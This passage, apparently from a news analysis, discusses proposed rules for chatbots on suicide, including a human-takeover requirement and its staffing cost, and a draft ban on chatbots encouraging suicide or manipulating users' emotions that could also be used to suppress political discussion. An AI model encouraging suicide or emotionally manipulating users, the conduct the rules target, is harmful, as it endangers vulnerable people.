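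If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. No American state requires this. It would address the complaint that a helpline number is easy to ignore, but it would be very expensive. Roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT users a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and spending twenty minutes on each would occupy nearly 11,000 full-time staff, who would need training to do it well.

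The draft bans chatbots from encouraging suicide or manipulating users' emotions. The same list of banned content includes material that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so a regulator could use the rules both to make companion chatbots safer and to stop them from discussing politics.
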